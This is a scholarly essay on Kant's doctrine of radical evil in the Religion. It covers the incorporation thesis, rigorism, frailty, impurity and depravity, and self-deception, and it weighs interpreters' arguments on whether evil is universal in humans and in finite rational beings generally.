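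Now suppose a guest pockets the ring. He knows it is hers, and this already gives him an incentive, *a*, to leave it alone. His conduct, like the magpie's, lacks agreement with the law. But since *a* was present, this lack is possible only if something real cancels *a*, and that is his choice to take the ring, −*a*. Similarly, a car may stand still because it is on level ground or because the handbrake holds it on a slope. The magpie had no such incentive to cancel, so only the guest has done evil.

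In the algebra, −*a* stands for the maxim the thief adopts, which opposes the law. It does not stand for the desire for the ring, since another guest might want the ring just as much and leave it where it is. We should therefore not take Kant's talk of quantities cancelling each other to mean that desires are competing forces.

Kant's argument is most convincing when the person has the moral law in mind, and less so for negligence. If the debtor forgets the loan, he doesn't seem to have chosen anything over repaying it. Kant could trace the lapse to an earlier choice, perhaps a policy of keeping careful track only of what other people owe him, but some people forget without having made any such choice.

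### Good or evil, never both

A person's disposition is their most basic maxim. Kant holds that everyone's disposition is either good or evil, never neutral or mixed. He notes that people call such views "rigorist" as a reproach, but he takes the term as praise (6:22).

Kant uses the algebra to argue against a neutral disposition. If the law is already an incentive, there is no middle point between adopting it and opposing it. He argues against a mixed disposition on the ground that the law of duty is single and universal. Someone who is good in one respect has taken this law into his maxim, so his maxim covers everything. If he were also evil in another respect, the same maxim would have to cover both everything and only some things, which is a contradiction (6:24–25).

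Suppose a man always repays his friends and always cheats on his taxes. If he follows the moral law with friends but not with the tax office, some further principle must determine where he follows it. Perhaps he is honest only with people whose company he would hate to lose. That principle ranks above the law because it determines when he obeys the law, so his honesty with friends doesn't make him partly good.

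An obvious objection is that real people are mixed. Kahn notes that it seems implausible to put someone who tells the occasional white lie on a level with Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps. Kant agrees that people are mixed, judged by experience. In two footnotes, he distinguishes the verdict of a human judge, who goes by conduct and finds some good and some bad in most people, from the verdict of pure reason, which concerns the basic maxim (6:25n, 6:39n). He also allows that evil comes in degrees. The liar and Eichmann share a kind of basic maxim but can differ in every other way.

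Scholars disagree about how much good this leaves in a person whose basic maxim is evil. On Walsh's reading, such a person acts from self-love even when doing what the law requires, so the tax cheat's honesty with his friends has no moral worth. Formosa takes rigorism more narrowly, as the claim that no single maxim can be both good and evil. He thinks that people with an evil disposition can still adopt good maxims, because only evil maxims need justification from a higher one. An anonymous reviewer of Formosa's article objected that either all maxims need such a justification or they don't. Formosa answers that a good maxim supplies its own. His reading gives a more recognizable picture of people, but it relies on treating good maxims as a special case.

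Kant's distinction between the two verdicts protects rigorism from counterexamples but also limits it. Since conduct doesn't reveal maxims, a lifetime of kind acts would not show that someone had a good basic maxim. The case for rigorism therefore has to rest on the argument that a law to which someone allows exceptions isn't their highest principle. That argument is strong, but it concerns what a person's principles imply, and we learn little from it about what the person is like to live with.

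Kant also admits that he can't explain why anyone adopts the basic maxim they do. They would not be responsible for it if a natural impulse explained it, and if another maxim did, we would have to ask why they adopted that one, and so on without end (6:21n). Reinhold complained to a friend in 1793 that he still found the doctrine incomprehensible, because a free act "can have no ground except freedom itself". Kant explains particular choices by the basic maxim, but he can explain the choice of that maxim no better than Reinhold can.

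### Weakness of will

The incorporation thesis is hardest to defend when people seem to be overpowered by an incentive. Suppose a father sincerely resolves to stop shouting at his children, then shouts at them that evening. He would say that his temper got the better of him. But if an incentive can move him only if he consents to it, it is unclear how his temper could have overpowered him.

Kant calls such cases frailty, the mildest degree of evil, and quotes St Paul's complaint, "What I would, that I do not!" (6:29). The frail person, he writes, has adopted the good into his maxim, but when the time comes to follow that maxim, the good is weaker than inclination. This sounds very much like the contest of forces that the incorporation thesis was supposed to rule out.

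Allison explains weakness as self-deception. On his view, the father chose to act on his anger rather than being overpowered by it, perhaps because his real maxim was to keep his temper unless the children provoked him enough. He deceives himself when he treats his temper as a fact about him that he can only regret. Formosa agrees that frailty often involves such rationalizing, but adds that not all evil does.

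Allison's reading keeps the father responsible, and many people will recognize themselves in it. But it fits awkwardly with Kant's statement that the frail person *has* adopted the good maxim, because Allison has to say that the father only thinks he has.

In *Kantian Moral Psychology and Human Weakness*, Tizzard (2021) criticizes Allison for looking for the fault in the maxims people adopt, and rejects McCarty's explanation that the strongest feeling prevails. In her view, the father's principle may be sound, and he fails in applying it. Kant calls this task practical judgement. Tizzard argues that it is difficult because general principles don't settle what to do in a particular situation and because strong feelings disturb a person's thinking about it. The father has to work out what patience requires at half past seven with a child screaming and dinner burning, and his anger makes that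 harder.

Tizzard takes literally what Kant says about the good maxim, and she lets desire influence people without simply forcing them to act. Her account has more difficulty explaining a father who hears himself start to shout, thinks "this is exactly what I said I wouldn't do", and carries on. Tizzard denies that a weak person can fully assess an act as wrong and then do it anyway because a desire is too strong. So she must say that something was missing from the father's judgement, and it isn't obvious what.

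Viljanen argues, more drastically, that for Kant people do not always act on maxims. Humans share with animals a capacity for desire that pleasure and pain can set in motion, and the incorporation thesis covers only part of what humans do. On this view, the father may have shouted without acting on any maxim. That is the most natural description of many outbursts, but it brings back Reinhold's problem on a smaller scale. Kant says that evil can lie only in a rule that the power of choice makes for itself, never in a natural impulse (6:21). If no maxim lay behind the shouting, the father's fault would have to be something else, such as never having tried to learn to control his temper.

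## Radical evil: ranking self-love above a law one acknowledges

Kant holds that evil can lie only in a rule that people make for themselves. He begins the *Religion* by asking what human beings are like before they choose anything, and he finds their appetites innocent and their reason sound. They go wrong by making it their rule to rank self-love above the moral law, though they can't help caring about both.

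### Three predispositions to good

Kant thinks that human nature includes three predispositions to good (6:26–28). The predisposition to animality consists of drives that need no reasoning: to stay alive, to have sex and look after any children, and to live with others. The predisposition to humanity needs reasoning, because it leads people to judge their happiness by comparing themselves with others. It also makes them want others to think well of them. The predisposition to personality is the capacity for respect for the moral law.

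People can misuse the first two predispositions. Kant compares this to grafting a cutting onto the stem of another plant. Merritt explains in *Kant on Evil* that a graft takes the energy of the rootstock and turns it to some other end. People graft gluttony, drunkenness, lust and lawless behaviour towards others onto animality.

The vices that people graft onto humanity develop more gradually. Suppose a violinist at first wants only for her colleagues to think she plays as well as they do. Then she begins to suspect that a new player is trying to outshine her, so she tries to outshine him as a precaution. Before long she is pleased when he plays badly. Kant thinks the natural purpose of such rivalry was to spur people to develop their abilities, but it can grow into envy, ingratitude and spite, which he calls "diabolical" in their extreme forms.

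Kant says that nothing evil can be grafted onto the predisposition to personality. He only hints at why, noting that this predisposition alone is rooted in reason that is practical of itself. He probably means that people can pursue food and reputation rightly or wrongly, whereas respect for the law has no object except following the law, so people can fail to act on that respect but can't use it to do wrong.

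Kant doesn't blame evil on the inclinations (6:35). We didn't give ourselves our appetites, so we aren't responsible for having them, and they also give us occasions to show virtue. He doesn't blame reason either, since he thinks reason cannot destroy the authority of its own law. The fault must therefore lie in what people choose to do with their inclinations and their reason.

### Frailty, impurity and depravity

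Kant calls the fault a propensity, which is a readiness to develop a certain kind of desire. For example, someone who has never tasted alcohol has no desire for it, but may be disposed to want more after the first glass. A propensity of that kind is part of someone's constitution, but people bring the propensity to evil on themselves. Kant distinguishes three degrees of it (6:29–30).

The father who resolves to stop shouting at his children and shouts that evening is an example of frailty, the mildest degree.

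An impure person does the right thing but needs an incentive besides duty to do it. *Kant on the Radical Evil of Human Nature* gives the example of people who donate to charity partly from duty and partly because the gift is tax-deductible. A woman might give 100 euros a month to a hospital, sincerely believing that she ought to, and stop when the deduction ends. Kant says the same of people who need a feeling such as sympathy to do their duty. Such incentives agree with the law only by accident, and on another occasion they could lead the same people to break it.

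Depravity is the propensity to adopt maxims that put other incentives ahead of the moral one. Consider a landlord who returns deposits to local tenants, who might sue him, but keeps those of students who have gone home abroad, though he knows the money is theirs. Kant adds that a depraved person's conduct may be perfectly lawful, as this landlord's would be if all his tenants were local and he returned every deposit for fear of being sued.

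Berg points out an apparent tension between these degrees and Kant's rigorism, which allows nothing between good and evil. Formosa answers that the three differ in grade but not in type, because each manifests the same ranking. This fits a later passage where Kant says an evil heart arises from frailty combined with impurity (6:37).

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Badass*, Timmons proposes instead that Kant's strict division applies only to the basic choice between good and evil, not to the characters we observe in people. He allows that an observed character may merely lack good will, which makes it neither good nor evil. That is a fairer description of the woman who gives to the hospital, since she is hardly opposing morality. But Kant writes that someone whose good conduct depends on other incentives is "despite all his good deeds" evil (6:31), so Timmons has to read this as applying only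 to her basic maxim.

### The argument that evil is a matter of order

Kant's central argument for locating evil in a ranking comes at 6:36. It has five steps.

1. Everyone adopts the moral law as an incentive. The law "forces itself upon him irresistibly", and a person with no competing incentive would simply follow it.
2. Everyone also adopts the incentives of self-love, because everyone has needs. This is just as innocent.
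3. Good and evil people therefore don't differ in which incentives they have. If adopting the law made people good and adopting self-love made them evil, everyone would be both, which Kant has already ruled out.
4. The two incentives cannot rank equally, so each person must make one of them the condition of the other.
5. Good and evil people therefore differ in which incentive they make the condition. A good person pursues happiness as far as the law allows, and an evil person obeys the law as far as happiness allows.

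As a rough parallel, two employees might both care about pleasing their manager and staying within the law. One will do whatever her manager asks as long as it is legal, while the other will obey the law unless her manager asks her to break it. On most days they do the same things.

Kant hardly defends the fourth step, saying only that people become aware that the two incentives can't stay on a par. The best defence is probably that the law commands unconditionally. A referee who gives equal weight to the rules and to a bribe, and tosses a coin when they conflict, is already corrupt, because the rules don't allow him to give the bribe any weight. Similarly, a person who ranks the moral law equal with happiness has already demoted it.

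Papish (2018), in *Kant on Evil, Self-Deception, and Moral Reform*, argues that evil can also take the form of an "overdetermined" will, in which a person tries to satisfy both incentives at once. Her example is Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which volunteers obeyed an experimenter's instructions to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Many protested and were visibly distressed. On Papish's reading, they cared about both doing right and getting along with the experimenter, and trying to have both left them deeply unsatisfied.

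Her account describes the volunteers' state of mind well, but it doesn't show that their incentives were equal. Kahn argues in his review, *Papish, Laura. Kant on Evil, Self-Deception and Moral Reform*, that the moral law can't lead anyone to adopt an immoral maxim, so people who act on one must have put self-love first. Even a sincere policy of doing only what satisfies both incentives puts self-love first, since someone who follows it will fail to do any duty that requires a real sacrifice. Pablo Muchnik's review, *Laura Papish, Kant on Evil, Self-Deception, and Moral Reform* (2019), adds that the volunteers' anguish could help them feel blameless. A person who suffers while giving the shocks can think of himself as doing his best in a terrible situation, and keep giving them.

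The ranking Kant describes in 1793 closely resembles the self-conceit he described in 1788. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy even says that evil people subordinate the moral law to self-conceit, but Kant's word at 6:36 is "self-love", which makes it clearer that evil people needn't want anything unusual. They may want a quiet life and a decent income, as good people do, and differ only in what they will do when the moral law conflicts with getting it.

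### Whether self-love can cover fanaticism and loyalty

Kant classes every incentive other than the moral law as self-love, which many readers find implausible. A suicide bomber doesn't seem to be looking after himself, nor does a clerk who destroys evidence to protect his party, knowing that he will go to prison for it. Goldberg (2017), in *Can Kant's Theory of Radical Evil Be Saved?*, defends Kant against three criticisms, including the charge that his analysis of evil is too simple and empirically false.

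The clerk is the easier case because self-love, in Kant's sense, includes generous inclinations as well as selfish ones. He is attached to his party and lets that attachment override his duty. The argument at 6:36 applies whether or not he gains anything, as long as he obeys the law only as far as his loyalty permits.

People can also ruin themselves by acting on an inclination. What Kant calls "passions" are more settled than strong feelings. Wehofsits (2020) explains that they are inclinations based on maxims, such as a desire for power or wealth, that a person consistently puts ahead of other reasons. Kant considered them ruinous for the person as well as morally wrong (7:267). A man with a passion for revenge may sacrifice his health, friends and freedom to it. Formosa uses Kant's theory of passions in *Kant on the Limits of Human Evil* to explain self-destructive evil.

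Papish keeps Kant's view that self-love aims at pleasure, but treats pleasure as a sign that people's lives are going well on their own terms. For some people, the easiest way to feel this pleasure is to avoid conflict. She suggests that Eichmann felt unhindered because he adapted so readily to the norms around him. Kahn suspects that many readers will find this portrait repellent. He points out that Eichmann arranged transports to the death camps even after the official word was to stop, and said he could go happily to his grave knowing he was responsible for millions of deaths. Kahn doubts that any theory based on pleasure can explain this, and is more sympathetic to commentators who let self-love include aims other than pleasure.

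A fanatic who sincerely believes that morality requires him to plant a bomb is harder for Kant to explain. If his belief is an innocent mistake, he resembles the shopkeeper who overcharges through bad arithmetic, and Kant's account of evil doesn't apply to him. If he adopted the belief because it suited his hatred, he did put self-love first, but an observer would have to know a great deal about him to tell the two cases apart.

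Goldberg concludes that Kant's theory is not fully adequate but offers significant insight into the psychology of people who do evil. The insight comes more from the idea of a ranking than from the idea of self-love. If self-love includes party loyalty, revenge and a liking for obedience, it means little more than "any incentive except the moral law", and explains little about why one person becomes a clerk who shreds documents and another an Eichmann. But the argument at 6:36 doesn't need a richer notion of self-love, because it depends only on whether a person ranks the law first.

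### Two traders and the root of their conduct

Kant calls this evil radical because it "corrupts the ground of all maxims" (6:37). The ground is a person's disposition, which guides their choice of more specific maxims. In *Radical Evil* (2018), Muchnik calls the root a spatial metaphor for where the evil lies. Formosa has found at least one passage, in Kant's ethics lectures, where "radically evil" means extremely evil instead. Kant also uses "radical" to suggest that the evil is rooted in the human species, a claim that needs a separate argument.

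The example of two traders, Anna and Bruno, shows how people's basic maxims can differ without the difference being visible. Each sells spices by weight and makes 100 sales a year. In 97 of these sales, honesty is profitable because the customers are local and would notice a short measure and tell their neighbours. The other three customers are travellers who will never return, so a trader could safely cheat each of them out of 50 euros. Anna's maxim is to make money as long as she can do it honestly, whereas Bruno is committed to honesty only as long as it is profitable.

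| Type of sale | Number a year | Anna | Bruno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty pays | 97 | Honest | Honest |
| Cheating pays | 3 | Honest | Cheats |

Bruno and Anna both care about honesty, and both would like the extra 150 euros. They act the same 97 times out of 100, so only the three sales to travellers show how each of them ranks these two incentives. If no travellers come one year, their conduct is identical.

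Bruno's cheating would also be hard to discover by sampling. An inspector who checked 10 of his 100 sales at random would have about a 73 per cent chance of missing all three bad ones, and one who checked 50 would still have about a 12 per cent chance. If Bruno knew about the inspections, he might decide that cheating was no longer worth the risk and give all three travellers the full weight, but his maxim would not have changed.

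Kant describes someone like Bruno in a year without travellers when he writes, "The empirical character is then good, but the intelligible character is still evil" (6:37). Empirical character is the pattern others can observe in a person's conduct, and intelligible character is the basic maxim behind it. Kant's example is a person who is truthful on principle because it saves the worry of keeping lies consistent. He also holds that adopting an evil basic maxim is itself a kind of act, and that this offence remains however often the person avoids particular wrongs (6:31).

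Anna's record of 100 honest sales doesn't prove that she puts the law first. Kant recalls a member of the British Parliament exclaiming that every man has his price (6:38). Anna wouldn't cheat for 50 euros, but perhaps she would for 50,000. If so, she ranks self-love above the law just as Bruno does, though it takes more money to make her cheat.

It sounds absurd to call Bruno evil if he has never cheated anyone, and almost as absurd if he has cheated three travellers. Goldberg also discusses this criticism, that Kant fails to separate evil from mundane wrongdoing and uses the word as emotional hyperbole. Timmons quotes a sharper version from Todd Calder, who objects that Kant treats the will of someone who tells the truth to gain a good reputation as no less evil than that of someone who tortures for pleasure.

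Part of this problem comes from the English word "evil." Jonathan Bennett translates the adjective *böse* as "bad" instead in his plain-English version of Kant's book, *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason*. Few people will object if we say that Bruno has a bad character because he would cheat whenever it was safe.

Calder's objection doesn't depend on the word "evil", since torture is much worse than merely bad. Timmons replies that Kant can measure how deep a person's evil goes by the vices they have developed. A torturer has grafted a delight in others' suffering onto the wish to compare himself with them, and Bruno hasn't. This seems a good reply, but it means we can't judge how bad anyone is from the ranking alone. We also need to know what they want and how much it would take to make them do wrong.

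The third criticism Goldberg considers is that Kant attends only to the wrongdoer's character and ignores the suffering of victims, which the critics see as the most important feature of evil. The travellers lose their 150 euros whether Bruno cheats from frailty or from depravity, and Kant's degrees of evil don't measure that loss. A theory of atrocity would have to measure it, but Kant was asking the narrower question of what goes wrong in a person who knows what is right and does something else.

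### How people hide the ranking from themselves

Bruno would probably be offended if anyone told him that he puts money before honesty. He can't stop recognizing the moral law, so he can keep both his ranking and his good opinion of himself only by avoiding a clear look at the ranking. Kant calls this a dishonesty by which we "throw dust in our own eyes" (6:38).

Kant finds the process in the biblical story of Adam and Eve (6:42), and quotes a line from Horace that means "change the name, and the story is about you". God forbids them to eat from one tree. They look for other incentives instead of treating the command as reason enough. Then they begin to doubt that the command is so strict, and conclude that obedience is only a means to something else they want. Finally, they put their desire above the law and eat.

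Bruno might go through the same steps with a traveller at his stall. He tells himself that the rule about giving full measure can't be meant to cover a few grams, and that everyone rounds up. Then he thinks that the point of honesty is to keep customers' trust, and this customer isn't coming back. By the time he weighs the spices, cheating no longer seems to him to breach anything important.

Kant calls this sort of reasoning *vernünfteln*, from *Vernunft*, "reason". Bennett's glossary explains it as a parade of over-subtle and possibly invalid argument. Such reasoning takes some ability, and a cleverer trader could find better excuses than Bruno's. In a note to the passage, Kant says that people only pretend to honour the moral law if they don't let it outweigh every other incentive in their maxims. He calls this a propensity to lie to oneself in interpreting the law.

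People also deceive themselves by taking credit for good luck (6:38). In a year without travellers, Bruno can compare his clean record with that of a trader across the square who was fined for fraud, and feel that he is an honest man. Kant says people in this position don't ask whether they would have done the same with a different temperament, upbringing or circumstances. Their conscience is at peace because nothing bad has happened, and they mistake this for innocence.

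Self-deception is puzzling because a person would have to know the truth to hide it from himself and not know it to believe the lie. Papish avoids the puzzle by comparing self-deception to the way a person in love overestimates the beloved. The lover has some grounds for her high opinion, and she dwells on them and pays less attention to everything else, without inventing evidence. Papish calls the result "a sophisticated and rationally mindful form of irrationality". Bruno may similarly be right that most traders round up, but he dwells on this and pays less attention to everything else.

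She also argues that self-deception is necessary for evil and helps it last. According to Muchnik's review, she thinks that people who silence their conscience remove an obstacle to self-esteem. They then feel that their lives are going well and come to like their way of acting for its own sake. On this view, Bruno's excuses would protect him from guilt over the 50 euros and also make him enjoy being what he sees as a shrewd trader who knows when a rule applies.

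Evil may not always require self-deception, since someone could surely think "this is wrong, and I'm going to do it anyway". Papish replies that such a person may know the truth and still fail to attend to it vigorously. But Russell (2020), in *Kant on Evil, Self-Deception, and Moral Reform by Laura Papish (review)*, observes that this is a very low standard for self-deception, because most people fail to attend vigorously to the truth much of the time. Formosa holds that people in the worst degree of evil may not need to deceive themselves at all.

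Kant's text gives Formosa some support. Kant says that people can observe, at least in themselves, that they consciously break the law (6:20), and he defines an evil person as someone who is conscious of the law but has adopted a maxim of occasionally departing from it (6:32). Bruno could cheat one traveller knowing it was wrong, but he would need his excuses to keep cheating for years and still think of himself as honest.

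## Is every human being evil, and would every finite rational being be?

Kant attributes the propensity to evil to every human being, "even the best" (6:32). Bruno, who cheats three travellers a year, seems to rank money above honesty, but Kant thinks Anna shares the propensity even though she has never cheated anyone. He says this evil is innate, and also that people bring it on themselves.

These claims are hard to combine. Nobody is to blame for an innate trait like the colour of their eyes. If people choose evil freely, they are to blame for it, but then it is odd that they all make the same choice. Grimm, in *Kant's Argument for Radical Evil* (2002), compares this to tossing a coin four billion times and getting heads every time. Anyone watching would stop believing the coin was fair long before the end, since the chance of even forty heads in a row is about one in a trillion.

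Kant denies that evil follows from the concept of a human being, since evil would then be necessary (6:32). He therefore has to show that evil is universal without being necessary. But he writes that "we can spare ourselves the formal proof", because experience offers so many woeful examples (6:32–33), including unprovoked cruelty and wars between states. A few pages later, he says in a footnote that he gave the proof in the previous section (6:39n), but that section mainly describes frailty, impurity and depravity.

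### A choice outside time

Kant explains how evil can be both innate and chosen by arguing that each person adopts their basic maxim in an "intelligible deed, cognizable only through reason without any time condition" (6:31). He had argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that earlier events cause every event in time. If Bruno had adopted his basic maxim one Tuesday, an earlier event would have caused him to, and he would not have been free. So Kant places the choice outside time, as the ground of everything Bruno does in time.

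In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (an older English translation of the *Religion*), Kant says evil is innate only in the sense that we must think of it as present before any use of freedom in experience, "though birth need not be the cause of it" (6:22). He also rejects the idea that people inherit evil from Adam and Eve, calling it the most inappropriate explanation of all (6:40).

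A choice made outside time is hard to make sense of. David Sussman finds the idea "completely unintelligible". Gordon Michalson objects that we could never know about such a deed if Kant is right about the limits of knowledge. Christoph Horn objects that Kant holds people responsible for something they can't be aware of having done.

Formosa replies in *Kant on the Radical Evil of Human Nature* that Kant asks us only to represent the choice as present from the start. Bruno may never have explicitly decided to put money before honesty, but whenever he cheats a traveller, his action makes sense only if money comes first for him. This ranking precedes the cheating logically rather than in time, as a premise precedes a conclusion. Formosa takes "at birth" to mean the birth of a person's freedom, which he says Kant places at around the age of twenty.

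The Kant scholar Allen Wood also rejects the metaphysical reading. In a chapter of *Kant's Anatomy of Evil* (ed. Anderson-Gold and Muchnik, 2010), he ridicules the picture of free agents "locked away in little monastic cells" in a world beyond experience. He thinks Kant used the idea of a timeless choice only to show that freedom and natural causes don't contradict each other.

*Kant's Idealized Imputation of the Propensity to Evil* (2025) interprets the timelessness through an analogy. Chemists use the idea of pure water, though they never find a pure sample. According to the article, Kant similarly idealized the way conscience holds people responsible. Everyday judgements of character allow for degrees and for differences between people, but the idealized judgement allows for neither and presupposes radical evil. "Timeless" then means only that the judgement doesn't depend on when someone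 did what. This explains how conscience could condemn a person's whole character for a single lie. But a standard of purity doesn't show that every sample falls short of it, so Kant would still need to show that everyone is evil.

Cabezas (2024), in *The Systematic Relation between the Notions of Predisposition to Good and Propensity to Evil*, asks why Kant made evil a deed instead of listing it alongside the three predispositions to good, which also belong to human nature and which nobody chose. Cabezas answers that, for Kant, what is objective in morality comes from pure practical reason, and that evil has no such objective side. Evil therefore can't be part of what makes someone human, so it must come from something the person does. This explains well why evil has to be a deed. Cabezas thinks it also accounts for the universality of evil, but the fact that evil must be chosen doesn't by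 itself show that everyone chooses it.

Formosa's reading has the same limitation. We can infer Bruno's basic maxim from his cheating, but Anna hasn't done anything that would let us infer hers.

### Why examples are not enough

Paul Guyer, whom Grimm quotes, thinks Kant's earlier arguments give the doctrine little support. He suspects it comes from "an odd mixture" of observation and a belief in original sin that Kant had never quite given up. Goethe was harsher, writing in 1793 that Kant had stained his philosophical mantle with radical evil so that Christians, too, would want to kiss its hem.

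The charge about original sin is the weaker part of Guyer's criticism. Kant rejects inherited guilt, and his argument that evil is a matter of how we rank our incentives doesn't rely on theology. Christian teaching may still have made him too confident that every human being is evil.

Guyer is more convincing about the evidence. Kant says we can't observe other people's maxims, and can't always observe even our own (6:20). Even if we could, we would learn only about the people we had observed. Suppose 999 people in 1,000 put self-love first. Someone who knew 300 people well would probably never meet an exception, although there would be about eight million exceptions in a world of eight billion.

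Formosa thinks there have probably been a few exceptions. He mentions Socrates and Thomas More, who accepted death when they could have saved themselves by doing what they thought was wrong. He concludes that evil is very widespread but that Kant hasn't shown it to be universal.

Kant could reply that we don't know why they did it, and that More may have wanted to be admired as a martyr. But then More's conduct can't show whether he was good or evil. Kant seems to have noticed the problem. When he quotes the remark that every man has his price, he adds "if this is true" and leaves readers to decide (6:38–39).

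### Arguments from finitude and from freedom

Several philosophers have tried to supply the missing proof. Henry Allison's version, as Muchnik presents it in another chapter of the 2010 collection, goes roughly as follows.

1. A being with a propensity to good would spontaneously prefer the moral law to its own happiness.
2. Only a holy will does this. Human beings can't help wanting happiness, and the law has to command them, so they have no propensity to good.
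3. According to Kant's rigorism, nothing lies between good and evil. Human beings must therefore have a propensity to evil.

Wood objects that this reduces radical evil to "a trivial practical corollary of our finitude". Someone who needs a command may still obey it. Muchnik similarly argues that human beings can put happiness first because they aren't holy, but that it doesn't follow that any of them do.

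In a later version, Allison says that human beings can't put duty first without considering the claims of self-love. But they can consider those claims and still put duty first. Suppose a woman finds 200 euros in a cash machine, thinks about her overdue rent, and hands the money in. As Formosa points out, Kant locates evil in "our will not to resist the inclinations when they invite transgression" (6:58n), and she did resist. Matthew Caswell's attempt to infer evil from the fact that morality is a struggle against temptation fails for the same reason.

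Allison's argument does show that human beings are open to temptation. It would show the same about every finite rational being, since Kant thinks they all necessarily want to be happy.

Seiriol Morgan looked for the proof in freedom. Muchnik reports that Morgan's 2005 article connects the priority of self-love with Kant's idea of negative freedom, which is independence from outside causes. The argument is roughly that a free will values its freedom, and doing whatever one likes seems freer than following a law. Putting self-love first would let a person satisfy their desires without that restriction, so a free will is attracted to doing so.

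Unlike Allison's argument, this explains how people can resent a rule even when they lose nothing by following it, like a man who would have worn his seat belt anyway but dislikes being told to. According to Kant, though, the attraction rests on a mistake, because people who obey the law of their own reason are already free. People can also feel an attraction without giving in to it. Muchnik adds that nothing in the *Religion* supports Morgan's argument, as Morgan admits.

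The argument's premises would apply to any being that chooses freely and has desires that a law might restrict, not only to human beings.

### An argument from growing up

Grimm bases his own argument on the fact that people are partly animal and partly rational, and that the animal part develops first. Young children do nothing wrong by following their needs and inclinations, because they can't yet grasp the moral law. By the time their reason develops, they are thoroughly used to getting what they want. The law then requires them to put it above inclinations they have always followed. They refuse in their first free act, and this is where evil begins. Kant similarly told his students that "the first development of our reason toward the good is the origin of evil" (28:1078).

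A family firm that hires its first auditor after twenty years might react similarly. The auditor may be right about everything, but the family is used to paying for its holidays with the firm's money.

Grimm admits that the argument has a gap. If people ought to obey the law, they can, so an occasional person might obey it from the start. He suggests in a note that this might be possible only in the sense that any citizen born in America could become president. That would make exceptions extremely rare, but it wouldn't rule them out.

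The argument would extend to any being whose desires are well established before it can reason about morality, but not to one that acquired reason and desires together, even if it were finite and had many needs.

### An argument from life among rivals

Wood traces evil to what Kant called "unsociable sociability" in a 1784 essay. The phrase, which echoes Montaigne, means that people need one another's company but also want to get their own way and be superior to others. Kant says that they seek a rank among fellows whom they "cannot stand, but also cannot leave alone" (8:21).

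1. Human reason develops only in society.
2. In society, people compare themselves with others and, like the violinist, go from wanting to be equals to trying to get ahead (6:27).
3. They come to care more about their condition, which can be better than a neighbour's, than about their worth as persons, which only the moral law can measure.
4. This amounts to ranking self-love above the law.

Wood's best evidence is a passage in which Kant says that a person's needs are modest until he lives among others. Kant adds that these others don't have to be wicked to corrupt him, since "it suffices that they are there" and they will make one another evil (6:93–94). Since rivalry also spurs people to develop their abilities, Wood concludes that evil has had a function in human history.

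Jeanine Grenberg objects that this blames other people for what each person chooses. Wood replies that society provides the conditions in which people choose evil but doesn't force them to. Grenberg also objects that some wrongs, such as suicide, needn't involve a rival. Wood agrees, but thinks rivalry explains why people misjudge their own worth, even if it plays no part in a particular act.

Grimm argues that evil must come before rivalry. He uses a remark from Kant's ethics lectures about a town where everyone eats rotten cheese (27:367). Kant says he would eat his share cheerfully, but would think himself unlucky if everyone else were well fed. On Wood's account, evil starts when he compares his food with his neighbours'. Grimm replies that even a contented cheese eater is probably doing what pleases him, and so already puts his own happiness first.

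Wood's answer to this is that if reason develops only in society, someone who had always lived alone would have no moral law to rank below his happiness. He would be more like the magpie that takes a ring than the guest who steals one. But this doesn't explain people who have learned the law and break it for reasons unrelated to status. Formosa argues more convincingly that radical evil and rivalry explain different things. People would break the law if tempted enough because they are radically evil, and rivalry helps to explain why so little temptation is enough.

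Wood's universal claim is also weaker than it sounds. He says that having a propensity to evil isn't the same as choosing evil, and that even a morally perfect human being might have the propensity without ever yielding to it. That would let him include Anna in the claim without accusing her of anything, but Kant says the propensity is itself morally evil (6:37).

Wood's account would apply to any rational beings that compare themselves with one another and care about the result. A being with no rivals, or one that didn't care how it ranked, would lack this source of evil.

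### The individual and the species

Muchnik thinks other interpreters created part of the puzzle by treating "disposition" and "propensity" as the same thing. In his view, a disposition belongs to an individual and the propensity to the human species. Anna could then have a good disposition and still belong to a species with a propensity to evil. This removes the problem of the coin that always lands heads, because individuals no longer all have to make the same choice.

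His proof relies on the preface to the *Religion*, where Kant discusses the highest good, a world in which people are happy in proportion to their virtue.

1. Happiness and morality both make claims on the human will, and the claims can conflict.
2. People can't act without thinking of a result. The result comes last in time, but it comes first in their thoughts.
3. They therefore tend to treat happiness, which ought to follow from virtue, as a condition of being virtuous.
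4. Nothing in human conduct gives us reason to exempt anyone from this tendency.

For example, a man might keep his promises because he ought to, and hope that he will live among people who trust him as a result. He thinks about that life so often that he begins to keep only the promises that seem likely to lead to it.

Muchnik acknowledges that his argument isn't a pure proof from reason, since it relies on a fact about human psychology and on observation. He also says that the species is an agent only figuratively. This is a serious problem for his account, because Kant calls the propensity evil on the grounds that someone is responsible for it, and a figurative agent can be responsible only figuratively. If every individual might have a good disposition, it isn't clear who is guilty.

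Whether the proof would extend to other beings depends on its second step. Kant calls the habit of looking to the result an inescapable limitation of human beings and "perhaps, of all other worldly beings as well" (6:7n).

### Beyond human beings

Kant's other remarks differ on whether evil extends beyond human beings. In the *Religion*, he describes good or evil character as "distinguishing man from other possible rational beings" (6:21), which suggests that evil might be peculiar to our species. But in his lectures on religion, he traces the evil in individuals to the limits that every creature necessarily has (28:1079). On that view, any finite rational being would have the same source of evil.

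The table shows how far each account would extend if it were sound.

| Account | Source of evil | Type of source | Would it extend to a non-human rational being? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison | Wanting happiness and needing to be commanded | Finitude as such | Yes, to every finite one |
| Morgan | The attraction of freedom without restrictions | Free choice combined with desires | Yes, if a law could restrict its desires |
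| Grimm | Desires that are established before reason | The way humans develop | Only if it developed in the same order |
| Wood | Comparison and the wish to be superior | Life among rivals | Only if it had rivals and cared about its standing |
| Muchnik | Putting the hoped-for result before duty | Human psychology | Perhaps, if it thought about results as humans do |
| Cabezas | A free act, since evil can't be part of a being's nature | None of these | Its evil would also have to be chosen, but it might not choose evil |
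| *Kant’s Idealized Imputation of the Propensity to Evil* | What an idealized conscience must assume | A standard for judging people | Only as a way of judging it, not as a prediction |

None of these accounts depends on anything that only a human being could have. But Allison's and Morgan's arguments, which apply most widely, show only that a being would be tempted. Grimm and Wood do more to explain why people give in, but they appeal to circumstances that a finite rational being might not share, such as having a childhood or rivals. So there is a good case that any finite rational being could rank self-love above the moral law, but a much weaker one that every such being would.

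## Other rational beings: the holy, the merely prudent and the devilish

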